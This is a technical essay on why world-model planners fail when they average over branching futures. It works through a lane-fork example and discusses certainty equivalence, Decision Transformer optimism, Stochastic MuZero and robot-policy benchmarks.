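A planner whose model predicts −0.4 calculates that both lanes are free and that taking either one carries no penalty, so it does not wait. The average penalty is actually 7 in the left lane and 3 in the right. A planner that keeps both branches calculates these averages before choosing, so it waits and incurs a penalty of 1.

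The first planner computes the cost at the average future, C(*a*, E[*y*]), for each action *a*. The second computes the average cost, E[C(*a*, *y*)]. The two can differ when the cost is not linear in *y*.

| What the planner knows about the other car | Its choice | Cost it pays on average |
|---|---|---|
| The average position, −0.4 | either lane | 7 (left) or 3 (right) |
| The more likely lane | right lane | 3 |
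| Five random samples | usually waits | 1.35 |
| Both lanes and their probabilities | waits | 1 |

The second row shows what a model trained on absolute error would provide. It predicts a real lane, but the planner still drives into the other car's lane 30% of the time. In the third row, there is about a 17% chance that all five samples show the car on the left, in which case the planner takes the right lane.

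Keeping both branches matters more here than getting their probabilities exactly right. Waiting is the best choice whenever the chance that the other car goes right is between 0.1 and 0.9, so a model that predicted 0.5 would lead to the same decision. But if the true chance were 0.05, taking the right lane at once would have an average loss of only 0.5, less than waiting. Training on the best of 256 guesses, as in DeltaWorld, would favour a probability of almost 0.5, so the car would wait unnecessarily.

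Higher stakes make rare branches more important. If sharing a lane carried a penalty of 1,000, waiting would be worthwhile even if the other car had only a 0.002 chance of going right. As Huang points out, an average future can look harmless even when an unlikely branch ends in failure.

Losing the branches also hides the value of information. Waiting helps only because the other driver will soon show which lane is free. A planner with a single predicted future treats the free lane as already known, so it never counts this information as a reason to wait.

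### When the average is enough

Now suppose a drone has to film the car after the fork and must choose its position *u* before the car turns. Its cost is the squared distance to the car, which on average splits into the same two terms as a squared-error loss:

E[(*u* − *y*)²] = (*u* + 0.4)² + 0.84.

A planner given only the average position computes the cost as (*u* + 0.4)². This is 0.84 too low for every *u*, so the planner still makes the best choice, *u* = −0.4.

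This extends to plans with many steps if the dynamics are linear and the cost is quadratic. In linear dynamics, each new state is a weighted sum of the last state and the action, plus a random disturbance that the action doesn't affect. The actions then move the average future without changing the spread around it, so a planner can replace every unknown quantity with its mean and still choose the best actions. Control engineers call this certainty equivalence. It also holds if the planner updates its means as new observations arrive.

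Many control problems, such as keeping a car near the centre of its lane in a gusty wind, come close to meeting these conditions. Avoiding a collision does not, because the penalty is zero until two cars touch and then jumps.

The branches also don't matter if the same action is best on all of them. If the automated car turns off before the fork, it can ignore which lane the other car will take. And a robot that can act slowly and look again after every small movement may see which branch has occurred before it has to commit.

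### Planning on good luck

A model can keep both branches with the right probabilities and still lead to a bad decision if the planner chooses the branch as well as the action. Let *z* be the other driver's choice of lane. The planner should find

min over *a* of Σ p(*z*) · C(*a*, *z*),

where the sum runs over both lanes. If it searches for the best combination of *a* and *z* instead, it finds

min over *a* and *z* of C(*a*, *z*).

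The best combination puts the automated car and the other car in different lanes. The planner expects no penalty, just like the planner that was given −0.4, but its average penalty is 3 or 7. *z* may work just like an action inside the model, as LeCun notes, but the planner can set only the action.

In Zhou, Wu and colleagues' hierarchical model, a planner chooses a future by choosing the noise. This therefore makes sense only if the noise stands for things the agent can bring about, and not for what other drivers do. Dreamer avoids the problem because it draws *z* at random during its imagined rollouts. A planner could also assume the worst *z* for each action. At this fork it would rightly wait, but it would also wait if the chance of a shared lane were one in a million.

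The same optimism occurs in models that treat planning as predicting a sequence. The Trajectory Transformer turns recorded states, actions and rewards into tokens and learns to predict them. It plans with a beam search that favours sequences with high predicted rewards. *Addressing Optimism Bias in Sequence Modeling for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) traces the model's optimism to this search. The sequences include the environment's responses as well as the agent's actions, so the search can keep a sequence because those responses were lucky.

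The Decision Transformer doesn't search. It receives a target for the total future reward and predicts the action that usually went with that total in the recorded data. This can go wrong when a good result depended on luck. Suppose that recorded drivers took the left lane, took the right lane and waited equally often. Among the drives with no penalty, 70% went right and 30% went left. None of these drivers waited, because waiting always carries a penalty of 1. The average penalty is 3 in the right lane and 7 in the left. A model given a target of zero penalty would copy the lucky drivers, and its average penalty would be 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 7 = 4.2, compared with 1 for waiting.

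More data wouldn't help, because the model's answer to the question is already correct. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a simple gambling problem in which a Decision Transformer given a high target return picks risky gambles over a better safe action, even with infinite data. The survey also cites a proof by Brandfonbrener and colleagues that the approach finds the best policy only under strict conditions, including a nearly deterministic environment. The title of *You Can't Count on Luck* (2022) refers to this failure.

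Asking for a cost of 1 would make the model wait, which is the right choice, but the user would have to know in advance that 1 is the best achievable average. *Addressing Optimism Bias* identifies this as the difficulty, since the usual rule is to ask for the highest return in the data.

### MuZero and Stochastic MuZero

MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, plans by searching a tree of possible moves inside a learned, deterministic model. Antonoglou and colleagues (2022), in *Planning in Stochastic Environments with a Learned Model*, extended it to games of chance. Their version, Stochastic MuZero, splits each step into two parts:

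1. The agent's action leads to an "afterstate". In backgammon, this is the board after a player has moved but before the other player rolls the dice.
2. A chance outcome, such as the roll, leads from the afterstate to the next state.

The search chooses actions by how promising they are, but it samples chance outcomes from their learned probabilities, so its plans can't rely on a lucky outcome. The chance outcome is a hidden variable with a fixed set of values. During training, an encoder infers its value from the next observation.

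Schrittwieser (2022), a co-author of the Stochastic MuZero paper, reports in a blog post that the model learned 21 possible outcomes in backgammon, the number of distinct rolls of two dice. In Go, which involves no chance, it learned only one. Stochastic MuZero beat the "Grandmaster" setting of the backgammon program GNUbg with a much smaller search. GNUbg examines several million positions for each move, because a position has about 20 legal moves and each is followed by 21 possible rolls.

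In the puzzle game *2048*, the player slides numbered tiles around a grid, and the game adds a new tile at random after each move. Schrittwieser reports that Stochastic MuZero strongly outperformed MuZero at it. But *LightZero* (2023) compared the two algorithms on versions of the game with different amounts of randomness, and found that Stochastic MuZero was only marginally ahead and began to struggle as the randomness increased. The two comparisons used different implementations, so it isn't clear how much MuZero loses by having a deterministic model.

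MuZero also did "surprisingly well" in the random environments of *Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2020), because it predicts the average future reward directly instead of predicting the next frame and then working out its value. For a single action, this average is exactly what a planner needs. At the fork, a point predictor trained with squared error on the costs would learn 7 for the left lane, 3 for the right lane and 1 for waiting. A planner using these numbers would wait, even though the model doesn't represent the two branches.

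With this shortcut, the model learns the average of only one cost, so if the automated car's task changed from avoiding the other car to following it, the three numbers would be useless. A model that kept the branches could work out the new costs without retraining.

The predictions can also be wrong for plans with more than one action. Suppose every recorded driver who waited then took whichever lane was free. The model learns that "wait, then go right" has a cost of 1. That is correct for drivers who look before they choose, but if a driver decided on both actions in advance, the average cost would be 1 + 3 = 4. *Causally Correct Partial Models* finds that some features of MuZero reduce this problem. For example, its learned preferences steer the search away from actions that were rarely chosen. The paper also notes that adding chance outcomes to the search uses up computation and makes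 the search shallower.

Results from *2048* support both points. The best program in *On Reinforcement Learning for the Game of 2048* (2022) is given the rules, so it can list every tile the game might add. It scored about 413,000 when it simply chose the move with the highest learned average score, and about 625,000 when it searched six steps ahead through moves and new tiles. So the average alone gave it two thirds of its best score. But each further step of search multiplied the number of positions by about 32, from some 4,400 at three steps to 4.4 million at five. Drawing the new tiles at random, as Stochastic MuZero does, worked about as well as listing them all, with scores of roughly 555,000 and 559,000 in searches of about the same size.

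*Vector Quantized Models for Planning* applies a similar search to chess, treating the opponent as part of a random environment. It represents the opponent's possible replies with discrete hidden variables and searches over these as well as the agent's own moves. This method did significantly better than a version of MuZero trained on the same kind of recorded data.

### One model, two planners

The programs in these comparisons differ in both their models and their ways of planning. Huang's navigation experiment separates the two by planning in both ways with the same trained model.

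The navigation test uses MDN-VJEPA, the mixture-of-Gaussians model that did best in Huang's test with two known branches, where its branch probabilities were off by about 0.01 on average. A simulated robot has to get past an obstacle. Whichever action it chooses, hidden randomness can send it along one of two routes, and each route also varies randomly. The model predicts the next 12 steps for each candidate action, and the planner chooses the action with the lowest predicted cost.

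| What the planner used | Collisions | Path length | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of MDN-VJEPA's prediction | 55.6% | 1.20 | 5.65 |
| MDN-VJEPA's full prediction | 0.25% | 1.16 | 1.18 |
| A single Gaussian | 0% | 1.45 | 1.45 |
| Weighted paths with no spread around them | 6.0% | 1.16 | 1.64 |
| The simulator's true distribution | 0.18% | 1.16 | 1.18 |

The first two rows come from the same network. When the planner used only the mean, it chose actions whose average path cleared the obstacle, although one of the two real routes hit it. When the planner used the full prediction, it found actions that made both routes safe, and its total cost was within 1% of the best possible.

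The planner with a single Gaussian never hit the obstacle. The Gaussian put probability between the two routes, which made short paths look dangerous, so the planner took a 25% longer detour. The total cost in the table is the path length plus 8 for each collision, so the detour would be worth taking only if the short path had a collision risk of at least 3.6%.

The fourth row is a simple model in the style of Branch-JEPA. It represented both routes, and its predictions were about nine times closer to the truth than the single Gaussian's, measured by energy distance. But its total cost was higher, probably because it left out the variation around each route, so the planner steered too close to the obstacle. A better forecast can therefore lead to a worse decision if its remaining errors understate the danger.

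Small errors in the branch probabilities did little harm. The version of MDN-VJEPA used for planning had an extra training term that makes its short-range and long-range predictions agree. This term increased the average error in the branch probabilities from 0.016 to 0.054, but the planner still did almost as well as one that knew the true distribution.

Huang built this environment to have the kind of branching that a mean hides, and the model received the robot's position rather than camera images. The experiment shows how much harm averaging can do, but not how often robots encounter such situations.

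### Robot benchmarks where averaging hardly matters

On common benchmarks, robots seem to rarely face decisions that losing the branches would harm. *Much Ado About Noising* (Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of training a robot to imitate demonstrations. A regression policy learns with squared error and returns one action for each observation. A flow policy starts from random noise and can return different actions for the same observation on different runs. Many researchers had attributed the success of flow and diffusion policies to their ability to represent several good actions.

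Earlier comparisons had often given the flow policies better networks. Pan and colleagues gave both kinds of policy the same networks and tested them on 28 benchmarks, with inputs that included positions, camera images and written instructions. The two did about equally well on most benchmarks. The flow policies were more than 5% better on only a handful of tasks, which needed high precision, such as inserting one part into another.

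The team then tested directly whether the flow policies' actions had branches that averaging would destroy. For each decision, they drew 64 actions from the policy and had the robot carry out the average.

| Task | Success with fixed noise | Success with random noise | Success with the average of 64 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-Hang (a precise assembly task) | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Kitchen (several subtasks in any order) | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
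| Push-T (pushing a T-shaped block) | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.95 |

If half of the actions had gone left around an obstacle and half had gone right, the average would have failed badly. Pan and colleagues also looked for branches in the situations where they most expected them. In Push-T, they put the robot on the block's axis of symmetry, where going left and going right are equally good, and all the sampled actions went to the same side.

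Pan and colleagues also replaced the human demonstrations for Tool-Hang with ones from a policy that always acts the same way in the same situation. The flow policy still did better, with a success rate of 0.72 against 0.64. The gap with human demonstrations was larger, 0.78 against 0.58, so variation in those demonstrations may explain part of it. They attribute the flow policies' advantage mainly to refining an action over several steps, with noise added during training. A policy that does this in only two steps, without learning a distribution, matched the flow policies.

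The demonstrations do contain different choices. In the Kitchen task, people completed the subtasks in different orders, and so did both kinds of policy. But there are few demonstrations, and each observation contains so many numbers that nearly identical observations rarely occur with conflicting actions. A regression policy can therefore learn to go left in one situation and right in a slightly different one. When Pan and colleagues illustrate data in which the same observation does lead to two actions, the regression policy outputs an action in the middle, as at the fork.

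*FF-JEPA* (Masip, Swinnen and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result with a world model. One predictor in the system predicts the features that will follow from the robot's actions, and another proposes a subgoal, a set of features for the robot to reach next. The team compared a subgoal predictor trained with squared error with one that uses diffusion. When the predictor samples several subgoals, the robot plans how to reach each one and follows the plan that gets closest.

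| Environment | Single prediction | Diffusion, one sample | Diffusion, four samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T (share of target covered) | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| LIBERO-Goal, a robot arm in a kitchen (success) | 89.0% | 79.0% | 82.5% |
| Basement, a four-legged robot in a building (success) | 82.0% | 91.8% | 90.7% |

The single prediction was best in two environments, and diffusion was best in the third, Basement. Diffusion's advantage there may have come from trying new subgoals rather than from representing the branching routes. Most of the single predictor's failures in Basement happened when the robot got stuck against a wall. The predictor kept producing the same subgoal, whereas the diffusion model produced a new one each time until one freed the robot. Drawing four samples at a time was no better than drawing one, which also suggests that the benefit came from trying again. These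 averages come from only two training runs.

### An agent's own action and another driver's

These results are good evidence that popular imitation benchmarks don't test whether a model can represent several futures. They are much weaker evidence about predicting other people, because the branches in these tasks are the robot's own choices. Pan and colleagues point out that, for control, a robot needs one effective action and doesn't have to reproduce everything the demonstrators might have done.

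Suppose both roads at the fork lead to the automated car's destination, and 70% of demonstrators took the left one. The table compares this choice with the earlier problem of predicting which lane another car will take.

| What the model does with the branches | Choosing the agent's own road | Predicting the other car's lane |
|---|---|---|
| Averages them | drives between the roads | pays 3 or 7 |
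| Keeps only the more likely one | arrives | pays 3 |
| Keeps both with their probabilities | arrives | waits and pays 1 |

Dropping a branch does no harm when the choice is the agent's own, because the agent can make the prediction come true by taking the road the model kept. But the agent doesn't control another driver, who may still take the branch the model dropped.

The same difference applies to the way regression policies avoid averaging. A policy can choose left or right based on an irrelevant detail in the camera image and still get the robot past the obstacle. But if a world model used such a detail to predict another car's lane, it would produce a definite but unfounded prediction, and the planner would rely on it.

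A benchmark for branching world models would therefore need branches that the agent doesn't choose. The best action would have to differ between branches, and the agent would have to commit to an action before seeing which branch occurred. Huang's environment has these features, but it is a small simulation.

### Randomness only where the task branches

Averaging can also ruin an agent's own actions if the demonstrations conflict. Jia, An and colleagues (2026), in *MARS Policy*, deliberately collected conflicting demonstrations. For one task, people picked up a cup by the rim 100 times and by the handle 100 times, from the same starting positions. In a simulated navigation task with four possible passages, a deterministic policy often averaged the routes and got stuck near an obstacle. In other simulated tasks, its success rate was very unstable, and on the same task it could either learn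 faster than the other policies or fail completely.

But even these tasks branch only at certain moments. A robot has to choose a passage at the junction, and after that there is only one sensible way through. Jia and colleagues therefore vary the amount of randomness during the task. An ordinary flow policy starts from pure noise, and their deterministic baseline starts from the robot's recent movements. Their own policy, MARS, starts from a blend:

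start = (1 − *w*) · recent movements + *w* · noise.

A small network sets *w* between 0 and 1 for each part of the action. When *w* is low, the policy also takes fewer steps to turn the starting point into an action.

Without a constraint, training would push *w* towards zero, because recent movements are usually closer to the right action than noise is. To prevent this, Jia and colleagues find moments in the demonstrations with similar recent movements and measure how much the next movements differed. The loss then penalises starting points that vary less than this. The measure doesn't distinguish a fork from ordinary variation around one route, but it only controls how much noise the policy gets, and the flow model can turn that noise into separate branches.

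The team tested MARS on eight simulated and four real tasks. On the real robots, its average success rate was 16.67% higher than that of an ordinary flow policy, although at least two of the four tasks had only ten trials per policy. MARS took about 5 milliseconds to choose an action, compared with 28 for the flow policy and 3 for the deterministic policy. It also kept a similar or better balance between the different ways of doing each task.

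A world model could save computation in the same way by sampling only when the future branches, but too little randomness would be a more serious mistake in a world model than in MARS. If MARS always picked up the cup by its handle, the robot would still have the cup. If a world model always predicted that the other car would go left, it would miss a 30% chance that both cars end up in the same lane.
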